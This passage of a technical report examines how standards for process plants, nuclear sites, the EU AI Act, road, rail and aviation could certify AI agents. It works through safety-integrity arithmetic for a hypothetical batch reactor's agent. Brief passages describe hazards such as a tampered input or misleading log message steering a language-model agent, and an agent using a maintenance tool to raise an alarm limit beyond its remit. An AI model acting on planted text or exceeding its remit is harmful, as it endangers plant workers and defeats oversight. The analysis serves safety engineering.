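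Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. It trained on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then tested the controller against past and live operating data and checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). For six months, the controller only recommended valve settings, which operators reviewed and entered by hand if they agreed.

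The controller then set the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators working at their former pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustment in that time. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met its specification. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. According to Yokogawa (2023), steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control, and the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. By September 2026, the controller had run for more than four years.

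Several safeguards did not depend on the learned controller. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the controller's commands. The plant's alarms remained active, as did its interlocks, which block or stop operations when certain conditions do not hold. The control system also worked with emergency shutdown devices and fire protection systems. Operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional control, and the companies had planned how to respond to a malfunction.

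Some of these safeguards were more independent than others. The interlocks Yokogawa describes are part of the same production control system that carried out the AI's commands, so one fault in that system might affect both the commands and the interlocks. The emergency shutdown devices are more comparable to the trip on the batch reactor. The two companies' announcements do not include a SIL for any of these systems or the number of times they had to act.

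Under TR 5469 the controller would be at usage level C, like the reactor's agent when it stays outside the trip. The deployment is good evidence that a learned controller can run part of a plant well for years, but much weaker evidence about dangerous errors. A SIL 1 function in continuous use may fail dangerously no more than about once in 11 years, so four years without problems on one column would not establish even SIL 1, the lowest level. ENEOS's statement that the model caused no problems also does not show how often the fixed limits stopped a bad command.

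The reactor's agent would be harder to assess than the Yokkaichi controller, which adjusts two valves from instrument readings. Engineers could compare that controller's choices with years of records from the same column, but no such records would cover all the messages the reactor's agent might read. The agent's developers could still follow the same sequence, from simulator to supervised advice to limited control, with independent protection throughout.

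### Nuclear sites

IEC 61513 is the general standard for instrumentation and control at nuclear plants. A companion standard, IEC 60880, covers software for the most important safety functions, such as shutting down the reactor. It calls for simple programs with predictable behaviour, a requirement that a large trained model can hardly meet. Nuclear practice also separates control systems from safety systems. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies IEEE 603, which requires that a failure in a control system not stop a safety system from working.

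Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves the operator to show how the plant meets them. For computer-based safety systems, it expects both evidence of excellent development work and independent checks of the finished product. An operator who bought a general-purpose language model could commission the independent checks but would struggle to show excellent development, because the model's maker did not build it to nuclear standards.

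The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of use. At the first, AI offers insight to a person who decides. At the second, AI and people make decisions together. At the third, AI decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it acts without human intervention. An agent as defined here would be at the third or fourth level. The plan uses these levels to prepare NRC staff for future applications, and including a level does not mean the NRC permits it.

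In September 2024, ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators say the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. They advise developers to start from established safety engineering and to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the AI may fail. The paper is a set of principles, so an operator cannot claim compliance with it as with a standard. It is most useful where failure would have mild consequences, as with an agent that sorts maintenance records. It sets no test or maximum failure rate for an agent that decides when to shut down a reactor.

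A machinery certificate would not fill this gap, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes machinery made specially for nuclear installations if complying with the regulation could undermine nuclear safety.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU law that covers AI in all these industries and places its main duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems. These duties cover matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. AI in a product is high-risk if a law listed in the act's Annex I requires a third party to assess the product, and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself.

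*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component with effect from 27 July 2026. AI now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation or performance does not qualify, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

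The second test can cover software that few people would think of as safety equipment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat AI that improves the efficiency of a household gas appliance as a safety component, because its failure could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide. The draft's examples also include AI that monitors gas in explosive environments, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

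The Yokkaichi controller also saves energy, so a European plant using a similar controller would have to determine whether the controller's failure endangers people. The definition does not mention other safeguards, so it is unclear whether a working shutdown system changes the answer. A cautious supplier would assume that it does not. The controller might still fall outside the high-risk category, because a plant that adds software to its own existing column may not be supplying a component of any product on the Annex I list.

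The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where the act's duties apply directly, to Section B, where most of them do not. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain in Section A. For machinery, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it.

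| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the uses listed in its Annex III, including safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in products under Annex I, Section A |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the move leaves workers in limbo for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, with no record to show why. The criticism is partly right, since the Machinery Regulation does not yet have an equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data or quality management. But the regulation already requires records of safety-related decisions for self-evolving systems,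 and the AI Act's own duties for AI in products would not have applied before August 2028 anyway. The move will weaken protection only if the delegated acts arrive late or demand less. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, likewise concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect depends on what those acts contain.

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the AI Act's duties into requirements that an assessor can check. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. The European Commission asked for standards on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research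 service updated in October 2026. One standard, on suppliers' quality management, was published in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

Under the Omnibus, machine builders may rely on harmonised AI Act standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for AI. This helps them little for now, because a quality management standard covers how a supplier should organise its work, and a supplier could meet it without knowing how often its agent makes a dangerous choice.

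A notified body that applies for designation under the AI Act must state which technologies it can assess. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies, separate from the codes for generative AI and for models that process images. A developer should check that a prospective assessor is designated for this code, but the standards that would specify what to measure are not ready.

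| Standard or law | Body | Position on AI | Gap for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849 | ISO TC 199 | No method for trained models | Cannot rate an agent that performs a safety function |
| IEC 62061 | IEC TC 44 | No method for trained models | Same as ISO 13849 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | ISO TC 299 | Conventional safety functions can limit an AI-controlled robot | Does not cover harmful choices within those limits |
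| Machinery Regulation | European Union | Third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components | "Self-evolving" undefined; no harmonised standard for AI |
| IEC 61511 | IEC SC 65A | Permits AI in ordinary control, separate from protection | No route of its own for AI in a safety function |
| IEC 61513 and IEC 60880 | IEC SC 45A | Predictable software for the most important functions | Large trained models do not fit |
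| Joint nuclear paper of 2024 | ONR, NRC and Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | Scrutiny depends on consequences and autonomy | Principles only, with no pass mark |
| AI Act | European Union; standards from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | AI safety components in many products are high-risk | Most standards unfinished; product duties start in August 2028 |

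## What the standards for road, rail and air allow

Shutting off the feed usually makes a batch reactor safe, so a conventional shutdown system can back up the agent that runs it. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so in transport the steering software itself often has to be safe. Road regulators now accept evidence that compares a learned function's performance with that of human drivers. The main railway and aviation standards still expect developers to trace software to written requirements, which they cannot do for a trained model.

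A driverless car's software is an AI agent as this report uses the term, so the road rules are the closest existing model for certifying such agents.

### Four documents and a missed pedestrian

Suppose a driverless shuttle in a town centre does not brake when a woman in a dark raincoat steps onto a crossing at dusk. Four ISO documents apply to such an accident, and they call for different evidence.

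The camera may have failed, for example because a damaged cable froze the picture and the software kept receiving an image of an empty crossing. ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Developers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avert it. These grades determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards in a driverless shuttle are harder to avert because no driver can step in. The evidence includes hardware failure rates and tests in which engineers freeze the picture on purpose and check that the shuttle stops.

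ISO 21448 covers harm that arises when nothing has failed. For example, the camera and the computer may work as built, yet the software does not recognise a person in a dark coat against a wet road. Developers look for conditions that could trigger this kind of harm, including dusk, rain and dark clothing. They also set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they consider reasonable, and use it to derive a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving without a certain event.

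ISO 21448 lets the developer set the value of the criterion. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving driverless vehicles in the EU, suggests an indicative value in a footnote. The value is 0.0000001 deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each ran 5,000 hours a year would cause about one death every two years. If each shuttle had to brake for a pedestrian twice an hour, and one failure to brake in ten was fatal, the shuttles could fail to brake in no more than one of every two million encounters. The real limit would be lower, because deaths from other hazards also count towards the total.

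The next question is why the software did not recognise the woman. A network that misses a person in one image out of a hundred may still be good enough, because the camera takes many images as the shuttle approaches. Four misses in a row would happen only one time in 100 million if the misses were independent, but a coat that blends into the road in one image will probably blend into the next three as well. The developers therefore need to know which people and conditions the network handles badly, and whether its training data included enough of them.

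ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements and their data. Developers derive safety requirements for the model and its datasets, such as a minimum number of images of people in dark clothing at dusk. They analyse the datasets for gaps that could lead to harm, test the model and combine the results in an argument that the AI element is safe. They also plan how to collect data in service and when to retrain and reapprove the model.

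PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods, so it does not exclude language models. It also has no pass mark. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements to achieve an acceptably low residual risk. Developers therefore have to make a separate safety argument for each project. A developer can follow PAS 8800 closely and still disagree with the assessor about whether the model misses too many people.

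The fourth document, ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole automated driving system. A better network might have saved the woman, but so might a radar, a lower speed near crossings or a rule against running in heavy rain. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*, ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on design, verification, validation and the period after deployment. It applies to level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and level 4 systems, which need no person within their operating conditions. The evidence would include tests of the complete shuttle and a justification of its operating conditions.

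### The UN regulation on automated driving

Unlike the voluntary ISO documents, the UN's new rules will be binding in many countries. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle rules, adopted them in two versions on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is not binding, and the United States, China, Canada and others can each decide whether to write it into national law.

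Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, there are 62 such countries, so 13 would have to object. That many objections are unlikely, because more than half of the countries voted in June, all in favour. The secretary of the responsible working party expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

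Both versions cover systems from level 3 upward. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and regulators check that the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

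After approval, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit performance data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the permitted conditions among the events to report. If the shuttle hit the woman, the report could show that the safety case did not cover dark clothing at dusk.

The rules contain few fixed tests. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The main benchmark requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

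In comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, said that this benchmark is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. The guidance accompanying the rules was unlikely to supply such criteria. A drafting proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* has each manufacturer explain how it defines such a driver, without presuming that any approach is better than another. One manufacturer might use a model of an attentive driver's reaction time and another the crash records of sober drivers, so the same shuttle could pass by one method and fail by the other.

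This flexibility makes sense because a shuttle in a town centre and a truck on a motorway need different comparisons, but it makes the result depend heavily on the authority that reviews the safety case. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, approval by one lenient authority could open the market in all of them. The working party has set up a workshop where authorities and manufacturers can compare how they apply the rules. It first met in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026).

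Consumer Reports also warns that a safety case could become an unreviewed statement by the manufacturer. This objection applies mainly to the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator usually steps in only after problems appear on the road. Regulation No. 185 requires an authority to review the case first.

The EU's 2022 regulation shows how fixed tests can complement a safety case. In town, a driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For vehicles that cut in, the limits follow from the physics of braking. The regulation assumes that an ordinary driverless vehicle starts to brake after 0.1 seconds, takes another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking and then slows by 6 metres per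 second every second. The shortest time to collision at which it must still avoid a crash then works out as:

time to collision = closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2

At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, this gives 1.64 seconds, the value in the regulation. An assessor can check such a requirement without deciding what a careful driver would do. But a few runs on a track give little information about rare errors. A shuttle that failed to detect one pedestrian in a hundred would still pass all of ten runs about nine times out of ten. The regulation therefore combines the tests with an assessment of the safety concept and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The certificate for safety management lasts at most three years.

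Regulators are also looking for ways to detect danger from vehicles in service before people are hurt. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The study used driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance measure scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Such measures could show a trend much sooner than crash counts, but they would reveal little about a shuttle that drives smoothly until it fails to detect a person.

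The UN rules assume that the software does not change how it drives by learning in real time on the road. A manufacturer can still retrain the model and release it as an update through a controlled process. The EU regulation was less strict in its original text, which the Commission has since amended. It required manufacturers that used continuous learning to document the data processing. The reactor's agent would fit the UN's assumption poorly because it writes notes for itself.

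The regulators also haven't settled how to treat systems in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. In October 2026, Japan proposed that they first identify the problems with these end-to-end systems and then decide whether the rules need changing. According to its paper, engineers can see little of how such a model decides, may be unable to reproduce a decision and struggle to find the cause of an accident. An agent built on a language model raises the same difficulties.

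### Rail

Driverless metros have run for decades without AI, because fences and platform doors keep people off the track and conventional signalling keeps the trains apart. On an open line, a driverless train has to detect people and obstacles itself. Developers want to use trained models for this, much as in the shuttle.

European railways use a family of standards from the standards body CENELEC. EN 50126 sets out how to manage safety and reliability over a system's life. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and requires a safety case. EN 50716 covers software. In 2023 it replaced EN 50128, which had been the main software standard for signalling.

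Engineers first set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a hazard may occur, and divide it among the functions that could cause the hazard. Suppose a railway tolerates a certain hazard once in 100 million operating hours, and either of two functions could cause it. If each function receives half the rate, it may fail dangerously at most 0.000000005 times per hour. That rate falls in the SIL 4 band, because the railway bands match the PFH bands of IEC 61508.

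As in IEC 61508, the rate applies to random hardware failures, and the SIL determines which development methods the software needs. EN 50716 has no accepted set of methods for bringing a trained model to SIL 1 or above. A model can still be used in a role with no SIL, such as alerting a driver to a possible obstacle while the driver remains responsible for looking out for obstacles.

When a railway makes a significant change, the EU's Regulation 402/2013 lets it justify the risk by following recognised codes, comparing the system with a similar one or estimating the risk explicitly. A developer could use the third method to argue from a model's measured error rate. But an independent body has to assess the argument, and no railway standard specifies how much data would be enough.

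German companies and research institutes worked on such an argument in safe.trAIn, a project led by Siemens that began in 2022 and used a driverless regional train as its example. Its engineers concluded that driverless trains cannot run on open lines with conventional automation alone. They proposed a process that combines system engineering, safety assurance and model development, and that continues as data come in from trains in service. The process is a proposal for assessors to consider, and following it does not give a model a SIL.

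*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculated the hazard rate of an obstacle detector for slow driverless freight trains. The calculation used the error rates of single detection channels and combined several channels through a voter. Under certain assumptions, the resulting rate was acceptable for some applications. It depends heavily on how independent the channels are. Fog could blind several cameras at once, just as a dark coat could make detection fail in four images in a row, and the calculated rate would then be too low.

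### Air

Aviation regulators expect each failure condition that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Historical records suggested that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore allowed system failures to cause one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe by itself.

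This calculation excludes software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers assign a level from A to E according to the worst failure that the software could contribute to. Level A applies to catastrophic failures. The level determines how thoroughly they must develop and test the software, but DO-178C states that the level does not imply a failure rate. The drafters considered statistical methods of estimating software reliability, but did not think the available ones gave results that deserved confidence.

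At the higher levels, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement, so that reviewers can find missing functions and code that meets no requirement. Developers can do this for the program that carries out a neural network's arithmetic, but not for the millions of learned numbers that determine whether the network recognises a runway. Processing a single image may run nearly every line of the program, so full code coverage in testing also shows little about what the network has learned.

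Manufacturers want learned functions anyway, for example to help pilots see in poor visibility or to predict the best flight path, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi (Leonardo Helicopters), Fabre (Airbus Helicopters) and Cofer (Collins Aerospace). The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them.

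The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in describing what could replace traceability. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning introduces "learning assurance", in which developers justify the choice of data, control the training and use measured performance as evidence that the model works well on data it has not seen.

The concept paper grades AI by how much authority it has. At level 1 it assists a person. At level 2 it works with a person, who may leave some decisions to it but still oversees them. At level 3 it acts with little or no human oversight. The paper covers only levels 1 and 2, and only models that no longer learn once EASA has approved them. An agent that acts without approval for each step could fit level 2 if a pilot watches it and can override it. An agent that flies the aircraft alone would be at level 3, which the guidance does not cover.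 In November 2025, EASA proposed turning its guidance into formal specifications and accepted ways of complying with them, again for levels 1 and 2.

The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, will be narrower. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, are writing it through their joint committee, G-34/WG-114. The first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, according to The Air Current. Such models learn from examples with known correct answers, such as images in which people have marked the runway.

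The committee began in 2019, published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024, and was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a June 2027 target for supporting information on the standard and for a study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

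These limits leave out most agents. Developers train a language model to predict text from a vast collection that nobody has checked for a particular task, then often refine it by reinforcement learning. Even with its weights frozen, such a model would be a poor fit for the first version of ARP6983/ED-324. The reinforcement-learning controller at Yokkaichi would also fall outside it. A network that recognises runways in camera images is much closer to what the committee intends to cover.

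### Whether good statistics are enough

Road rules accept statistical performance as evidence for a learned function at the highest level of criticality, including driverless steering and braking, but only as part of a safety case, alongside an audit and monitoring in service. The railway standards accept failure rates for hardware but give a learned function no route to SIL 1 or above, so a developer would have to persuade an assessor with an explicit risk estimate. In aviation, DO-178C does not accept statistics in place of traceability at any level that affects safety. EASA's guidance and the new industry standard would accept statistics as part of learning assurance, but neither has a settled way to approve a learned function whose error alone could destroy an aircraft.

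The numerical targets explain less of this difference than they seem to. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies separately to each of about 100 failure conditions. Together these come to one failure in ten million hours, which matches the EU's figure of one death in ten million hours of driving. Aviation is still much stricter because a single air crash can kill hundreds of people.

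A more important reason is that road regulators can compare the software with human drivers, whose crashes are frequent enough to count. Operators such as Waymo also collect large amounts of driving data. Airliners crash too rarely for a similar comparison, since a billion hours is more than 114,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation's conventional software also works very well, so a learned function has to compete with that software rather than with an average driver.

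The reactor's agent has neither a large fleet nor a good human baseline. One reactor produces only about 150 batches a year, and few plants have a figure for how many dangerous errors a competent and careful operator makes per thousand batches. The agent's developers could borrow the structure of the road rules, with a safety case, an audited management system and reports from service, but they would need other evidence for the error rate. They could also keep the independent trip, so that safety depends less on that rate.

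| Standard or rule | Body | Statistical performance as evidence for a learned function | Gap for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | ISO TC 22 | Not for errors that occur without a fault | Does not cover wrong decisions by working equipment |
| ISO 21448 | ISO TC 22 | Yes, against a criterion the developer justifies | No fixed value for the criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO TC 22 | Yes, within an argument about the AI element | No pass mark for residual risk |
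| ISO/TS 5083 | ISO TC 22 | Yes, alongside tests of the whole vehicle | Guidance for driving at levels 3 and 4 only |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | UN World Forum | Yes, for the whole driving task, within a safety case | Not yet in force; assumes no learning on the road |
| EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 | CENELEC | No accepted route at SIL 1 to 4 | A trained model needs its own risk argument |
| DO-178C | RTCA and EUROCAE | No | Learned behaviour does not trace to requirements |
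| EASA guidance | EASA | Yes, as part of learning assurance | Excludes level 3 autonomy and learning in service |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 | Yes, as part of a controlled development process | First version limited to frozen, supervised models |

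## Setting the numerical safety target

An independent trip allows the batch reactor's agent to make some mistakes without hurting anyone, but engineers still have to decide how dependable the trip must be. They list the events that could lead to a fatal release, estimate how often these would place a demand on the trip, and compare that with the frequency of fatal releases they will tolerate. The trip must fail on few enough demands to keep fatal releases within that frequency.

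### How an agent's action can be dangerous

| Kind of dangerous action | Example in the batch reactor |
|---|---|
| Wrong action | The agent raises the feed rate beyond what the cooling jacket can handle |
| Right action in the wrong plant state | The agent starts the feed while the stirrer is standing still, so the ingredient builds up and may react all at once when the stirrer restarts |
| Too early or too late | The agent increases the cooling only after the reaction has begun to run away |
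| Too short or too long | The agent keeps feeding after the full recipe quantity has gone in |
| Omission | The agent leaves the feed running when the cooling water fails |
| Outside its remit | The agent uses a maintenance tool to raise an alarm limit |

Adler and Klaes point out that even a protective action such as a shutdown can do harm in the wrong situation. If the agent responded to an alarm by stopping every pump, it would also stop the one that circulates the cooling water.

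Most of these categories come from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain step by step in *STPA Handbook*. Analysts draw a diagram of the human and automatic controllers, the commands they give, and the feedback they receive. For each command, they ask whether a hazard could result from giving it, withholding it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it for the wrong length of time.

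Leveson and Thomas state that these four categories are provably complete, but analysts can still miss hazards. They can overlook a plant state in which a command is dangerous, or actions outside the agent's remit if they list only the commands it is supposed to give. They should instead list every command that the agent's tools and access rights make possible.

Each entry must include the circumstances that make the command unsafe. Opening the feed valve is a normal part of every batch, but opening it while the stirrer is stopped is dangerous. The analysts turn this into a constraint that the agent must not open the feed valve unless the stirrer is turning. They then look for reasons the agent might break it. For example, the agent might rely on an old log entry, or the plant might have no sensor for the stirrer's speed. The designers could add a sensor and a conventional interlock that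 keeps the valve shut until the stirrer turns. The agent's mistake would then place a demand on the trip only if the interlock also failed.

A component failure list would probably miss this hazard. Engineers compile one by asking how each part can fail, so they would find a stuck valve, a frozen transmitter and a crashed computer. But all of these parts are working when the agent starts the feed at the wrong moment. A crashed computer is also a less likely cause of trouble than engineers might assume from the list. According to ARIA (2015), a French government accident database, the hardware of automatic controllers accounted for only 8% of failures recorded between 1981 and 2009 at the sites of ten international oil companies.

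Leveson and Thomas give an example from naval aviation. In a planned test, a pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead, even though no component had failed. An agent could cause similar accidents because it also chooses how to carry out an instruction.

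According to Leveson and Thomas, comparative studies showed that STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. They promote the method, so this is not neutral evidence. The developers still need a component analysis for the trip, because its valves and transmitters can break.

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same four questions to the control of advanced AI systems and finds several unsafe versions of each control action. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a safety-analysis tool built around a language model. It treats the engineer on call and the checks around the model as controllers too. The hazards it finds include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing. The reactor's agent could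 have both problems, the first from a misleading message in the maintenance log and the second from a model update between batches.

STPA assumes the worst case, disregards existing safeguards, and does not estimate how often any of this will happen. Leveson and Thomas also object to putting probabilities on software and human errors. The functional safety standards still require some allowance for a controller's dangerous failures.

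### The limit on what an ordinary controller can claim

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 limit how optimistic this allowance can be. If the developers have not built a controller to the safety standard, nobody may assume that it fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times per hour, or about once in 11 years.

IEC (1997) included this rule in a draft of IEC 61508, and IEC (2003) repeated it in the first edition of IEC 61511. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, quotes the same limit from the current edition of IEC 61511. The British regulator HSE also uses it in *Control systems*.

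The limit is also the highest failure frequency allowed for SIL 1. A developer who claims a lower frequency is therefore claiming at least SIL 1 performance, and has to design, test and maintain the controller to that standard. There is no accepted way to do that for a class III agent, so the designers of the trip must assume at least 0.0876 dangerous failures a year, however good the agent's record is.

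Marszal says that this clause draws more complaints than any other, because most control loops perform much better than its limit. Companies usually round the limit up to 0.1 a year, which would mean ten dangerous failures a year in a small plant with 100 loops. Marszal accepts that this is pessimistic but defends the limit, partly because plants often change ordinary controllers without a formal review. This argument applies even more strongly to an agent, because editing its instructions may change its behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee.

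But the limit could be too optimistic for an agent. According to IEC's summary of the clause in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, the limit is the lowest rate a developer may claim, and the developer still has to show that the controller achieves it. As support, the 1997 draft accepts operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database of generic equipment. Conventional control loops have decades of records, but no comparable database covers agents that run reactors.

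Under the draft, developers can use the figure of 0.0876 only if they also keep the controller separate from the safety functions and identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, which requires a thorough hazard analysis. If they cannot meet these conditions, the controller itself becomes a safety-related system and needs a SIL.

### The target for the reactor's trip

Suppose the plant's owner tolerates one fatal release from the reactor in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that only the agent's dangerous commands cause demands, and that every demand the trip fails to meet causes a fatal release. If the evidence supports the lowest permitted rate for the agent, the trip needs:

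PFDavg = 0.0001 ÷ 0.0876 = 0.00114

This PFDavg is within SIL 2 but near its stricter edge, so ordering "a SIL 2 trip" isn't enough. A trip with a PFDavg of 0.005 is also SIL 2, but would allow a fatal release about every 2,300 years. Even the 61508 Association's example trip, with a PFDavg of 0.00129, narrowly misses the target. Other causes of demands make the target stricter. If a cooling pump that fails once in ten years also causes demands, the total demand rate rises to 0.1876 a year and the required PFDavg falls to 0.00053, which is SIL 3.

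Now suppose the evidence shows that the agent issues a dangerous command twice a year. The example trip would fail to meet one of them about every 390 years, 26 times as often as the owner tolerates. Because demands now come more than once a year, the measure changes to PFH:

PFH = 0.0001 ÷ 8,760 = 0.0000000114 per hour

This is within SIL 3 and close to SIL 4. The calculation no longer includes the number of dangerous commands, because the engineers assume that a demand will soon follow any dangerous failure of the trip, and so count each such failure as a fatal release. For the same reason, IEC 61511 does not allow them to use the demand rate when they set a target per hour.

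| Dangerous commands per year | Target for the trip | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0876 (lowest rate allowed) | PFDavg of 0.00114 | 2 |
| 0.5 | PFDavg of 0.0002 | 3 |
| 2 | PFH of 0.0000000114 | 3 |
| 156 (one in every batch) | PFH of 0.0000000114 | 3 |

The trip needs SIL 3 if the agent issues dangerous commands more often than once every ten years. An agent outside the safety function can therefore change what the assessor has to certify. An owner who wants to install the cheaper SIL 2 trip needs evidence of the agent's error rate.

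An owner without that evidence could design the trip for a demand in every batch, as in the last row of the table. The target would be no stricter than for two demands a year, but frequent trips would wear the valves, and staff would have to empty the catch tank each time. The trip also wouldn't protect against dangerous commands that don't raise the pressure, such as draining hot liquid while someone is working below.

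### Credit for the agent and the operator

The agent may also prevent accidents, for example by stopping the feed when a cooling pump fails. IEC 61511 lets a plant count an ordinary control system as a layer of protection, but limits the credit to a risk reduction factor of 10. According to Kenexis, the current edition keeps this limit. Even if the agent responded correctly to 999 of 1,000 pump failures, the plant could claim credit for only 900.

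The agent should not be credited with reducing the risk from its own mistakes. If it overfeeds the reactor because it has misjudged the temperature, it will probably misjudge the need to stop as well. According to a note in the 2003 edition, part of a control system may also cause the event it is supposed to prevent.

An operator who watches the plant through separate alarms can provide some protection against the agent. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, even in a well-designed system. If the operator caught nine in ten of the agent's dangerous commands, the trip would face 0.2 demands a year instead of two and would need a PFDavg of 0.0005, which is still SIL 3.

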